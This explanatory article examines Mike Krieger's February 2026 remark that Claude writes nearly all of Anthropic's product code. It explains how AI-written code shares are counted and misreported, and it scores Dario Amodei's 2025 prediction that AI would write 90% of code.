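# Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude writes nearly all of its code

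## What Mike Krieger said about Claude and Anthropic's code

On 3 February 2026, Mike Krieger said in a public conversation that Claude was writing effectively all of the code for most of Anthropic's products. Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, was by then leading Anthropic's Labs team. Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then hold a conversation or write prose and software. The company sells Claude through chat applications and Claude Code, a programming tool released as a research preview in February 2025. Its own engineers also use Claude Code, including to build Claude Code.

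The remark got a lot of attention. It seemed to confirm a March 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within months. Some commentators took it to mean that AI had begun to build better AI by itself, which is a much stronger claim. How much we can conclude from the remark depends on what "writing the code" means in a software company and what else must happen before code reaches a customer.

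### How code gets into a product

A software company keeps the source code of its products in a codebase, a shared set of files that can run to millions of lines. Engineers normally work on a separate copy. When a change seems ready, the engineer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes with every new or altered line marked and a note on their purpose. Automatic tests run on it. Then, in a step called code review, someone other than the author checks it for faults and either asks for corrections or approves it. After approval, the engineer merges the change into the codebase, and customers get it with the next release. When many people merge at once, a program called a merge queue lines the changes up and tests each against the latest codebase, because two changes that work separately can still break a product together.

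Plenty of code never goes through this process. A researcher may write a script to run one experiment or tidy one data file, then delete it the same afternoon.

The first widely used AI coding tools completed the line or function the programmer was typing. A coding agent such as Claude Code takes an instruction in ordinary English, searches the codebase, edits files, runs the program and its tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

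Suppose an engineer wants users of a chat application to be able to save a conversation as a PDF. She opens Claude Code and types a paragraph asking Claude to add a button to the menu, reuse the existing print layout, and leave out any messages the user has deleted. Claude looks through the codebase and returns a plan. The plan would also put the user's uploaded files into the PDF, so she tells Claude she doesn't want them there. Claude then edits nine files, runs the tests, and fixes the code after two tests fail. She tries the button herself and finds that it works on a short conversation but hangs on a very long one. She describes the problem, Claude rewrites that part, and she opens a 400-line pull request, which a colleague approves.

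The engineer in this invented case typed none of the 400 lines, so it is accurate to say that Claude wrote 100% of the code. But she decided the feature was worth having, kept people's uploads out of it, and noticed that it hung.

Krieger has described his own work in much the same way, though with a later and stronger model. In Every's *How Anthropic Uses Claude Fable 5 With Mike Krieger*, he talks of giving Claude a complex task at bedtime and finding it done in the morning. If a remote service fails overnight, for example, Claude writes a temporary stand-in, documents it, and makes the repair when the service comes back. "Of course you review the result," he adds. Engineers presumably had to step in more often with the earlier models they had in February.

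Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described the work left for people similarly when he explained why Anthropic was still hiring developers. "Someone has to prompt the Claudes," he wrote, and someone has to talk to customers and decide what to build next. Willison (2026) posted the remark on 14 February.

### The conversation with Jeetu Patel

Krieger spoke at the second annual AI Summit held by Cisco, the network equipment company. Cisco (2026) had announced that the event would take place in San Francisco and be livestreamed for free. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, interviewed him. According to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*, Krieger told Patel that "Claude is now writing Claude", and then said, "Right now for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing." He added that the company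 had built "all the right scaffolds around it to let us trust it".

Krieger's figure applies to "most products", so it excludes some. It also doesn't cover code outside products, such as the programs that train new models or the scripts that researchers run once and discard. The word "effectively" allows for some lines that people typed. The figure was an informal remark on stage, and ITPro's account gives no line count to support it.

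Krieger's sentence doesn't give enough information to work out a company-wide percentage, because it covers only "most products." If Claude wrote 99% of the new code for eight products and 60% for two older ones, "effectively 100% for most products" would be a fair description. But if those two older products accounted for half of all the new code, Claude's share across the ten would be about 80%. Nothing in the talk suggests that Anthropic's products divide up this way.

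An analyst who attended reported a slightly softer version. TheCUBE Research's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Claude produces "the vast majority, and in many cases nearly all, production code" at Anthropic, meaning the code that runs in the products customers use. Because this is a paraphrase, ITPro's direct quotation is better evidence of Krieger's wording. The two are compatible, but the analyst's version is probably the safer summary of the whole company. According to the same account, reviewing, auditing and integrating code now hold Anthropic's teams back, as does agreeing on a product's design and direction.

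Krieger used "scaffolds" to mean whatever lets Anthropic's staff rely on code they did not write, though AI developers often use the word for the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. His main example was using Claude a second time, as a hostile reviewer that looks for security holes in a pull request. theCUBE Research reports that he also recommended three guardrails to other companies: sandboxing (running the AI where it can't damage anything outside), permissions, and observability (keeping records of what the AI does). All this makes it plausible that the code is good enough to ship, but it doesn't establish how good the code is. ITPro quotes no figure for faults before or after the change.

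Krieger also mentioned pull requests of 2,000 to 3,000 lines when talking about the Labs team. *The Era of Autonomous Development* (2026), a news write-up of the talk, puts a typical pull request at 50 to 200 lines. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* says the team develops experimental products and tries unpolished versions on early users. People starting a new product write a lot of new code at once, with little existing code to break and few customers to upset. Krieger's figure therefore doesn't show that the engineers who maintain Anthropic's main chat application were merging 3,000 lines at a time.

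Very large changes are also harder for a person to take in. AI Engineer (2026), writing up a later conference interview with Krieger, observes that Claude may have to break down its reasoning on finished work before a person can respond usefully. The same interview includes a story about a colleague with no technical background who asked Krieger to change an internal product. Krieger realised that his next step would be to ask Claude, and wondered why the colleague needed him in between.

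Krieger had run Anthropic's product organisation for two years, until three weeks before the talk, so he was well placed to know how its teams worked. He was also representing a company that sells a coding agent, in front of an audience that Cisco counted at more than 120 senior executives in the room and over 18 million people online. That is a reason to want figures, which Anthropic's later disclosures partly supply, but not much of a reason to think he made the claim up, especially as colleagues were saying similar things about their own work. Five days before the summit, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months. Krieger's statement is more informative because it covered most of the company's products, while Cherny was describing only his own habits, and he runs the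 Claude Code team, where one would expect the practice to be furthest along.

### Where the coverage went wrong

Krieger had given up his job as Anthropic's chief product officer in January, though many outlets still called him that. Anthropic announced that month that he was joining Labs to build alongside Ben Mann and that Ami Vora would lead the product organisation. *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* (Field, 2026) reported that he would co-lead Labs with Mann and that his formal title would be "member of technical staff".

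The journalists' mistake is understandable, because Cisco itself was inconsistent about Krieger's title. Cisco's *Enterprise & AI*, the web page for the session, lists him as "Lead of Anthropic Labs" at the top but as chief product officer in the biography below. Halfway through, the biography also switches to describing someone called Kevin, apparently Kevin Systrom, the other founder of Instagram. Cisco's *Newsroom post-event recap* uses the old title too. The mistake somewhat affects how the remark reads, because a serving chief product officer would have been describing teams he managed, whereas Krieger was describing teams he had recently handed over, plus one small team he still helped run.

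Dropping the word "most" was a more serious slip. Singh (2026), in *‘Claude Writing Claude’*, reports Krieger as saying that Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, and the article's headline applies "nearly 100%" to the whole company's code. *The Era of Autonomous Development* goes further and says Claude writes effectively all the code for "its own development and products". This extends the claim to the company's research side, which the quoted sentence doesn't mention. The same article attributes the huge pull requests to "staff engineers", and Singh attributes them to "teams" in general, but Krieger was speaking of Labs.

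*The Era of Autonomous Development* also reports, as news from the summit, that the volume of code had forced Anthropic to rebuild its merge queue. Krieger had already told that story in a 2025 interview, Lenny's Podcast's *Mike Krieger*. He said there that the company had to "completely re-architect" the queue, and guessed that Claude Code was by then producing "probably over 70%" of pull requests. He may have repeated the story on stage, but neither ITPro nor theCUBE Research reports it, and the near-identical wording suggests that the article mixed up two occasions. Readers who rely on the article will date the rebuilding to 2026, but it happened earlier, when AI wrote a noticeably smaller share of the code.

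In Krieger's description, a person still submits the work and deals with Claude's objections. "I'll put up pull requests and Claude will come back," he told Patel, as ITPro quotes him, before describing the criticisms that Claude returns. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Era of Autonomous Development* that a person is now "removed from the loop of creation entirely".

"Claude is now writing Claude" probably did the most to encourage the grander readings. Claude is the name of both a set of products and the models inside them. Krieger's percentage was about the products, which are ordinary software. A model is a very large collection of numbers that a training process sets automatically, and no human or AI writes those numbers out. People do write the programs that carry out the training, and they decide which training methods to try and how to interpret the results.

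### What came before and after the talk

When Krieger spoke at the summit on 3 February, the newest Claude model on public sale was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Two days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and its competitor OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, each with documents that discuss the model's part in the developer's own work. Krieger's talk therefore can't describe work done with either new model as a public product, although much of the coverage came out after the releases (Singh's article is dated 9 February) and can make the talk seem like a comment on them. Anthropic's engineers may well have been using a version of Opus 4.6 before its release, as AI companies commonly test new models on their own staff, but Krieger doesn't attribute the 100% to any particular model in his quoted remarks.

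People have used Krieger's sentence as evidence for three different claims. The first is that Claude writes the text of the code, and this is the only claim he put a number on. Checking it requires a specified body of code and a rule for deciding who wrote each line.

Another claim is that Anthropic's engineers are more productive with AI than they would be without it. The usual measure is uplift, the ratio of the work a person completes with AI to the work they would complete without it. Having AI write most of the code doesn't necessarily mean that uplift is high. If an engineer spends a day instructing Claude and correcting its mistakes on a change that would have taken a day to type, the pull request is fully AI-written but the uplift is one, meaning no gain in productivity.

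The largest claim is that AI is automating AI research. Making a new model takes a lot of code, but people also have to choose which ideas to test, run the experiments and interpret the results. AI could write all of a company's code while its researchers still made those decisions. If AI did all of this work without people, it would be designing and developing its own successor, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

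## What the percentage of AI-written code counts

The AI-written share is the amount of code that a person or program credits to an AI model, divided by the total in some stated body of code. Krieger described the total only roughly, as "most products", and didn't explain how anyone had worked out the AI-written amount. Between January and September 2026, people at Anthropic gave figures from 70% to 100%. Claude's part in the work probably grew over those months, but much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted.

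### One engineer, one product or the whole company

The clearest of the 100% figures is Boris Cherny's, because it covers only his own code. In the January post on X about his two months without coding, he added that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had shipped 22 pull requests the previous day and 27 the day before that, as Nolan reported. By June he was putting the stretch at eight months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*. (Counting from the January post gives something nearer seven, but he did say "I think".)

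An engineer knows whether he has been typing code, so there isn't much reason to doubt his account of his own work. But we learn very little from it about his colleagues, and a few heavy users can account for most of the lines counted. In a team of ten, for example, one engineer might merge 2,700 lines, all written by Claude, while the other nine merge 100 lines each that they typed themselves. Claude's share of the team's code would be 75%, although nine of the ten engineers never used it.

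Anthropic has given two figures for Claude Code. A spokesperson told Nolan in January that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code, and in June Cherny told a conference audience that it was "100% written by Claude Code". The share may have risen, or the two figures may measure different things. Claude's share of all the code now in a product can differ from its share of the code added this month. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* describes the 90% as a share of the codebase, which would include every old line still in use. Suppose a product has 100,000 lines, of which people wrote 10,000 and Claude wrote the rest. If Claude wrote all of the next 25,000 lines, its share of the whole product would rise only from 90% to 92%.

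Anthropic's later company-wide figures cover only new code. Claude's share of all the code the company runs could be lower than 80% or 90%, because that code may still include plenty from the years when Claude wrote almost none.

Even for new code, Anthropic's people gave different figures in January. Cherny thought that "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of the company was AI-generated, while the spokesperson put the company-wide figure between 70% and 90%. The spokesperson's range is the better evidence. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, published at about that time, gives the same range. It announced a measuring tool for customers and said the company had used such data itself. Cherny gave his impression in a social media post, and his own team is not typical.

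The published range of 70% to 90% is ambiguous in two ways. It refers to code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could include code that an engineer and Claude worked out together. It also applies "across teams", which might mean that some teams were at 70% and others at 90%, or that Anthropic could only place the overall figure somewhere between the two. The company-wide share falls inside the range on either reading, so "nearly 100%" doesn't fit it.

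### Merged code or everything anyone ran

When most people ask how much code a programmer has written, they mean merged code. It is also the easiest code to count, because the company records every merge. But a count of merged code leaves out throwaway scripts, and people ask Claude to write a lot of those.

The difference can be large. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put Claude's share at about half of merged lines but probably nearer 90% of all code that was "at all useful". The wider count is much harder to make, because nobody keeps a reliable record of deleted scripts and it isn't obvious what should qualify as code. A one-line command that moves some files is code in a sense, and a coding agent may run hundreds of those in an afternoon.

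Redwood Research also proposed excluding the code that a model writes as practice while being trained to program. Models write huge amounts of this code, and no employee reads most of it. Counting it would push the AI-written share close to 100% at any company that trains models this way, whatever its engineers were doing. Redwood's definition therefore covers only the sort of work that employees sometimes do or might have done. This includes code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as an extra web page for browsing experiment results, as long as an employee might plausibly have written it.

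The percentage also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic's customer tool can count either lines or pull requests, and it attributes a pull request to Claude if at least one line was written with Claude Code. If Claude writes ten lines in each of nine out of ten 100-line pull requests, it has contributed to 90% of the pull requests but written 9% of the lines. Krieger's guess in his 2025 interview, "probably over 70%", was about pull requests, so we can't compare it directly with the later figures for lines.

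The same tool also counts the lines that users accept while working with Claude, without subtracting lines that are later deleted. If an engineer accepts a 50-line function from Claude and then accepts two 50-line rewrites of it, the count goes up by 150, although only 50 lines end up in the product.

### How a program decides that Claude wrote a line

A finished file doesn't show who typed what. Somebody has to reconstruct it, and the fullest public account of how to do so is Anthropic's documentation for the customer tool. (Anthropic's figures for its own code may come from a different program.)

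When someone merges a pull request, the tool looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to two days after it. It compares the lines added by the pull request with what Claude produced in those sessions, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. It counts matching lines as Claude's. It leaves empty lines and lines with only a bracket or other trivial punctuation out of the count.

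People often change what Claude has written before they merge it. The tool still credits the code to Claude unless the developer's version differs from Claude's by more than 20%. That is a sensible rule for measuring typing, but a small edit can matter a lot. Suppose Claude writes a rule that lets customers withdraw money only when their balance is greater than the amount requested, and an engineer changes it to "greater than or equal to" so that customers can withdraw their full balance. She has added only one character, so the line presumably still counts as Claude's.

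Ordinary programs, with no AI in them, write many of the files in a modern codebase. A lock file, for instance, lists the exact version of every outside component that a product uses, and it can run to thousands of lines. The customer tool excludes lock files and several other kinds of generated file from both Claude's lines and the total. If a company includes them in the total, Claude's share looks smaller.

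Anthropic calls the tool's results "deliberately conservative", and most of the rules do tend to undercount Claude's code. The tool misses code from a session more than 21 days old, and it doesn't cover people who use Claude through another company's software. It could also overcount, for example when a person types a common line that Claude had also produced while editing the same file. Such errors are probably much rarer than the misses, at least in companies where people use Claude heavily.

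### Anthropic's figures from January to September 2026

Anthropic published its most careful figure in early June 2026, in an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI's part in developing AI. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May. The share was in the low single digits before the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

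The next company-wide figure came with Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires first filing a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form S-1. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. According to a report on the filing by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September.

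| Date | Who gave the figure | Which code | Share | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, in Nolan | His own | 100% | Everything he shipped |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, in Nolan | The rest of the company's | "Pretty much 100%" | Not stated |
| January 2026 | Spokesperson, in Nolan | The whole company's | 70% to 90% | Not stated; Anthropic gives the same range for code written "with Claude Code assistance" |
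| January 2026 | Spokesperson, in Nolan | Claude Code's | About 90% | Not stated |
| 3 February 2026 | Mike Krieger | Most products' | "Effectively 100%" | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | The whole company's | More than 80% | Merged lines attributable to Claude |
| June 2026 | Boris Cherny, in Lichtenberg | Claude Code's | 100% | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Amended prospectus, in Europa Press | The whole company's | More than 90% | Contributions to the code |

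The company-wide rows don't quite establish a steady climb. A true figure of 85% in both January and May would fit everything Anthropic published. The rise from May to September looks better supported, but "more than 80%" and "more than 90%" are both minimums, so it could be as small as from 89% to 91%.

The September figure may also use another unit, since "contributions" could mean lines or whole changes. Lines seem more likely, because Europa Press reports that Anthropic also gave engineers' output as an average daily volume of code contributed. Investors can sue a company over false statements in its prospectus, which is a reason to trust the September figure more than a remark on stage.

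### What footnote 3 reconciles

*When AI builds itself* contains a second number, and news outlets used different ones in their headlines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the share of merged code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the higher number, which comes from a footnote, though the article gives both and explains what each covers.

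In that footnote, the third, Anthropic acknowledges that its leaders had publicly estimated Claude's share at 90% or more. For example, TechSpot reported that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had said "90%-plus" on a podcast. According to the footnote, the leaders' estimates include scripts and experimental code, while "more than 80%" covers only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic thinks the lower figure is too low even for merged code, for two reasons. Its attribution program misses some lines that Claude wrote, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include auto-generated code, which people didn't write by hand either.

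An invented example shows how much these choices can change the percentage. Suppose a company merges 20,000 lines of code in a month. Claude wrote 17,000 of them, but the company's attribution program detects only 16,200 of those. Ordinary software generated 2,000 lines, and people typed the remaining 1,000. In the same month, staff ran and discarded 30,000 lines of scripts, of which Claude wrote 29,700.

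| What the company counts | Claude's lines | All lines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, as the program attributes them | 16,200 | 20,000 | 81% |
| The same, after crediting the missed lines | 17,000 | 20,000 | 85% |
| The same, after also dropping auto-generated lines | 17,000 | 18,000 | 94% |
| The same, after also adding throwaway scripts | 46,700 | 48,000 | 97% |

All four percentages describe the same month's work. The largest increase, from 85% to 94%, comes from excluding lines that neither Claude nor a person wrote.

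Scripts alone can account for the gap between Anthropic's two figures, but only if there are a lot of them. If Claude wrote 80% of merged lines and all of the scripts, there would have to be as many lines of scripts as of merged code to bring the combined share up to 90%. That is quite possible at a company that constantly runs experiments. If the other two corrections also raised the share, fewer lines of scripts would be needed. Anthropic doesn't give the size of any of the three corrections, so outsiders can't calculate the corrected share.

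The footnote has some indirect support. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude's attributed share was 80%, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. It seems unlikely that engineers were typing more code than before while saying they had nearly stopped. So either the attributed share was well above 80%, or much of the remainder was auto-generated files and code Claude wrote that wasn't attributed to it. This check is rough because it combines a figure for the typical engineer with one for the whole company.

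The footnote helps less with what Krieger said in February. He was talking about products, so throwaway scripts can't explain why his number was higher. The attribution gaps and the auto-generated lines could explain part of the difference, and his word "most" could explain more, if people were still typing a fair amount of code for the products he left out or for the company's research systems. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown by product that would settle it. Krieger's statement is therefore compatible with the May figure, but the footnote doesn't confirm it. (theCUBE Research's version of the talk, in which Claude produces "the vast majority" of production code, fits the May figure without any corrections.)

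The February headlines that applied "nearly 100%" to all of Anthropic's code are much harder to reconcile with the other figures. If "nearly 100%" means 98%, and Claude's attributed share of merged lines was 80%, then people could have typed only about two of the remaining 20 percentage points. The other 18 would have to be auto-generated lines or lines that the attribution missed. The footnote doesn't rule that out. But Anthropic's leaders said "90% or more", even using the broadest count available. The company had every reason to promote its coding tool, so they would presumably have given a higher number if they had believed one.

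### What the share leaves out

None of these versions records who decided what the code should do. In the PDF example, the engineer chose the feature and caught two problems with it, but Claude's share was 100%.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An automated classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to Claude or to the user. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, the classifier credited users with about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The study covered Claude Code users in general, so the split may be different among Anthropic's own engineers.

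Claude may also be deciding more of what gets built. In June, Cherny said that in most Claude Code sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting", and that on many mornings he woke to pull requests that Claude had thought of itself, Lichtenberg reports. That would be a much bigger change than a rise in the AI-written share from 90% to 95%, but the share wouldn't reflect it, because Claude can write 100% of a team's code whether the engineers specify every feature or let Claude choose them.

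Difficulty doesn't affect the fraction either, since a line of button text counts as much as a line that took days to get right. The percentage can therefore understate Claude's contribution as well as overstate it. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days. The fix may have been only a line or two, which would barely change a monthly count.

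A high share also doesn't mean that anyone needed the code. An engineer might type 1,000 lines a month, as she always has, and now also ask Claude for 9,000 lines of charts and small tools that she would never have made time for. Claude would then have written 90% of her code, though she types as much as before. One reason Redwood Research gave for not inferring large productivity gains from the percentage is that AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Some of the extra work is surely useful. Anthropic's staff have used Claude for cleanup that they had put off for years, and cleanup often means removing code. The customer tool counts only added lines, so deleting 5,000 obsolete lines wouldn't change Claude's share.

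## Dario Amodei's 90% prediction checked against the record

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that programming was one of the areas where AI was making the most progress. According to the official transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He didn't say whose code he meant or how it should be counted.

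Three months from that evening was 10 June 2025, and six months was 10 September. The twelve months ran out on 10 March 2026.

The second half of the prediction is much weaker than the first. "I think we'll be there" is a forecast that can turn out wrong. "We may be" only says that something is possible, and it's hard to say what would refute it. Amodei gave no probability for either half. (A few minutes earlier he had put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", but that was for a much broader forecast about AI matching Nobel Prize winners within two to four years.)

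"The code" could mean all the code in the world or only the code at companies like his own. Froman's question was about jobs in general, which favours the first reading. But Amodei introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", so he may have been extrapolating from what he saw at Anthropic. Most journalists thought he meant everybody's code. Fortune (2025) reported three days later that AI would be writing "90% of all the code produced". It quoted the "may" in the second half of his prediction correctly in the article, but omitted it from a photo caption, which said AI would be writing all code by the following year.

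Amodei also said programmers would still have to specify what a program is for and the conditions it has to work under, make the overall design decisions, fit new code to existing code, and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had to do these things, though he thought AI would eventually take over those "little islands" too. So he wasn't predicting that a company where AI writes 90% of the code would need only a tenth of its programmers.

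### What Amodei said after the deadline

In September 2025, when the six months were up, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He complained that people thought his prediction was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. Redwood Research quotes the remark and points out that 70% is very different from 90%. If Claude writes 70% of the code, people write 30%, which is three times their share if Claude writes 90%.

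Amodei went further in October, in an interview with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. He said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, it was "absolutely true". Benioff asked whether he meant that the model was writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei replied, "not uniformly". This is a much smaller claim than 90% of all code. For example, if half the teams are at 90%, the other half are at 40%, and every team writes the same amount of code, the model writes 65% of the company's code.

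MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East left out the qualification about teams in its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. In a video transcript from Salesforce's 2025 Dreamforce conference, another Anthropic speaker also omits it, giving 90% as the share of "the code we write today". Boris Cherny told NPR that "most code is written by Claude Code" but wouldn't give a percentage because "We're still working on the science," as WYSU's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) reports. Cherny had reason to promote Claude Code, so he would probably have cited a company-wide figure of 90% if Anthropic had a solid one that October.

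When Amodei defended his March prediction to Benioff, he mentioned other companies, which would have been irrelevant if the prediction had been only about Anthropic. He seems to have meant it more broadly and then defended it by citing the places where it held up best.

By early 2026 he was describing the prediction as both true and unimportant. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel objected that compilers already write all the lines of software. (A compiler is an ordinary program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run.) Nobody concludes from this that compilers do all the work. Amodei agreed with him. The 90% had "happened at Anthropic", he said, but it was "a very weak criterion". He then listed the milestones that he thought people had confused with it:

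- AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
- AI writes all of them.
- AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
- AI does all of today's tasks, while engineers move on to managing and other higher-level work.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

This list is helpful and fits what he said in March 2025 about the work left for programmers, but it doesn't show whether the first milestone was reached on time. Amodei recalled making the prediction "eight or nine months ago", when it was more than ten months old. That was probably a slip, but the later date would move the six-month deadline from September to about the end of 2025, when Claude was writing a higher share of Anthropic's code.

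### Ryan Greenblatt's examination

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the most thorough check of the prediction in October 2025, a little over seven months after Amodei made it. He treated it as a prediction about Anthropic alone. He called this the charitable reading because he thought the prediction would look substantially worse as a claim about all professional software engineering.

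His public evidence was the original interview, Amodei's remarks that September and October, and a claim by an Anthropic employee at The Curve, an AI conference, that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. He had also talked privately with Anthropic employees. From this he estimated that AI had written about 50% of merged lines and probably nearer 90% of all useful code. He thought a minority of teams had reached around 90% of merged lines.

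Greenblatt's 50% is an outsider's estimate, and readers can't check the private conversations behind it. It is compatible with Mike Krieger's 2025 guess of over 70%, which was for pull requests, not lines of code. It also fits Amodei's "on many teams" and, barely, Cherny's "most code". Anthropic's official range three months later was 70% to 90%, so if Greenblatt was right in October, the share must have risen quickly over the winter. That is plausible, since Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. But his estimate may also have been somewhat low.

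Greenblatt then scored the forecast. He took "three to six months" to mean a median of about 4.5 months and roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. On that reading, Amodei gave about a 35% chance to what happened. Greenblatt had expected a miss, and he guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit" if he had written down his own probabilities.

A bit here is a unit for comparing two forecasters. You divide the probability one of them gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave, and take the logarithm to base 2. One bit means that the winner thought the outcome twice as likely as the loser did. Suppose Greenblatt had given a 75% chance of a miss. On the simplest version of the calculation, his lead would be

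log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits.

Even someone certain of a miss would have scored only about 1.5 bits better than someone who gave the prediction a 65% chance of coming true. Forecasters who say 65% should be wrong about a third of the time, so this one miss is fairly weak evidence about Amodei's judgement.

Greenblatt was more bothered by how Amodei had reported the result. Amodei first called the prediction "absolutely true," though Greenblatt estimated that it was false, and then narrowed the claim without clearly correcting it. Greenblatt didn't blame the journalists who reported the first version. He concluded that people shouldn't trust Amodei's offhand statements much, even on simple factual matters, particularly when Amodei has an incentive to make AI progress look fast. His larger worry was that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit a mistake if its forecast of very powerful AI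 by early 2027 turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's approach to safety depends partly on people trusting what it says about how capable and dangerous its models are.

Greenblatt also gave Amodei some credit. He said that people often misquoted the original prediction by leaving out the "may", and that a careful reader of the whole Benioff exchange could get roughly the right picture. He praised Amodei for making specific forecasts at all, and asked for more of them with clearer terms.

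Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Greenblatt publicly. Amodei's statement to Patel that the 90% "happened at Anthropic" repeats the disputed claim without a date or a definition. Greenblatt had also asked the company to publish its figure somewhere more official, such as a system card (the technical report released with a new model), and to explain what the figure included. *When AI builds itself* did much of this eight months later, and its third footnote separates merged code from other code much as Greenblatt had.

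### Scoring the prediction for Anthropic's code

The two readings need separate scores. The table covers merged code except where it mentions a wider count.

| Date | Predicted share | Anthropic's code | All the code in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | 90%, at the earliest | Not reached | Not reached |
| 10 September 2025 | 90%, at the latest | Not reached; perhaps close if every useful script counts | Not reached |
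| 10 March 2026 | "Essentially all", as a possibility | Probably not reached company-wide; Krieger had claimed it for most products | Very probably not reached; unknown for all code that AI generated |

No company-wide count from June 2025 is public. But if Claude was writing about half of merged lines in October, it was very unlikely to have been writing 90% in June.

The evidence for September is Amodei's own "70, 80, 90%" and Greenblatt's estimate from the following month. The prediction looks most accurate if it covers all code, including scripts that researchers run once and delete. On that count, Claude's share may have been near 90% around the deadline. An AI company runs a great many experiments, and someone who works there might naturally count the code for them. But Amodei was speaking to a foreign policy audience about employment, and he gave no sign that he was including such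 scripts.

Amodei's forecast for March 2026 was that AI would be writing "essentially all" code. Krieger had said nearly that in February, but only about most of Anthropic's products. The company as a whole had probably not reached that level. Anthropic gave a range of 70% to 90% in January, and in May it could attribute "more than 80%" of merged lines to Claude. Anthropic considers the May figure too low, and Claude's true share of the lines written by either Claude or a person could well have been above 90% by then. Whether 92%, for example, counts as "essentially all" is a matter of judgment, but programmers would probably say it doesn't, because they would still be writing about one line in twelve.

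The first published company-wide count above 90% appears in Anthropic's amended prospectus and covers September 2026, a year after the six-month deadline. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes the count as Europa Press does. The original filing apparently included a similar figure, because LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) appeared on 27 October, six days before the amendment.

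The September count shows that Anthropic had passed 90% by then, but not when. If the company used the same method in May and September, it probably passed 90% over the summer, 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, since it is unlikely to have published "more than 80%" in June if it could have said 90%. Crediting Claude with the lines that the attribution program misses, and leaving out auto-generated files, would move the date earlier, perhaps into the winter or spring. Counting every useful script might move it back to late 2025.

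Greenblatt had expected Anthropic to reach 90% 9 to 15 months after the prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. He was probably right if we make those corrections to the count of merged code, and a little too optimistic if we count only the code that Anthropic's program attributes to Claude. Amodei's forecast was therefore too early by between a few months and a year. That is a fairly small error, given that AI had written almost none of the company's code at the start of 2025. Someone who dismissed the prediction in March 2025 and expected AI's share to stay below half for years would have been further off.

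### Scoring it for all the world's code

On the wider reading, Amodei was clearly wrong in 2025. Google and Microsoft adopted AI coding tools early and sell them, and neither was close to 90% when he spoke. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late 2024 that AI generated more than 25% of the company's code. Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave a figure of "maybe 20%, 30%" in April 2025. That figure is an imprecise measure of AI use because he was talking about code already in Microsoft's codebases, much of which must be old, and he described it as "written by software", which needn't mean AI.

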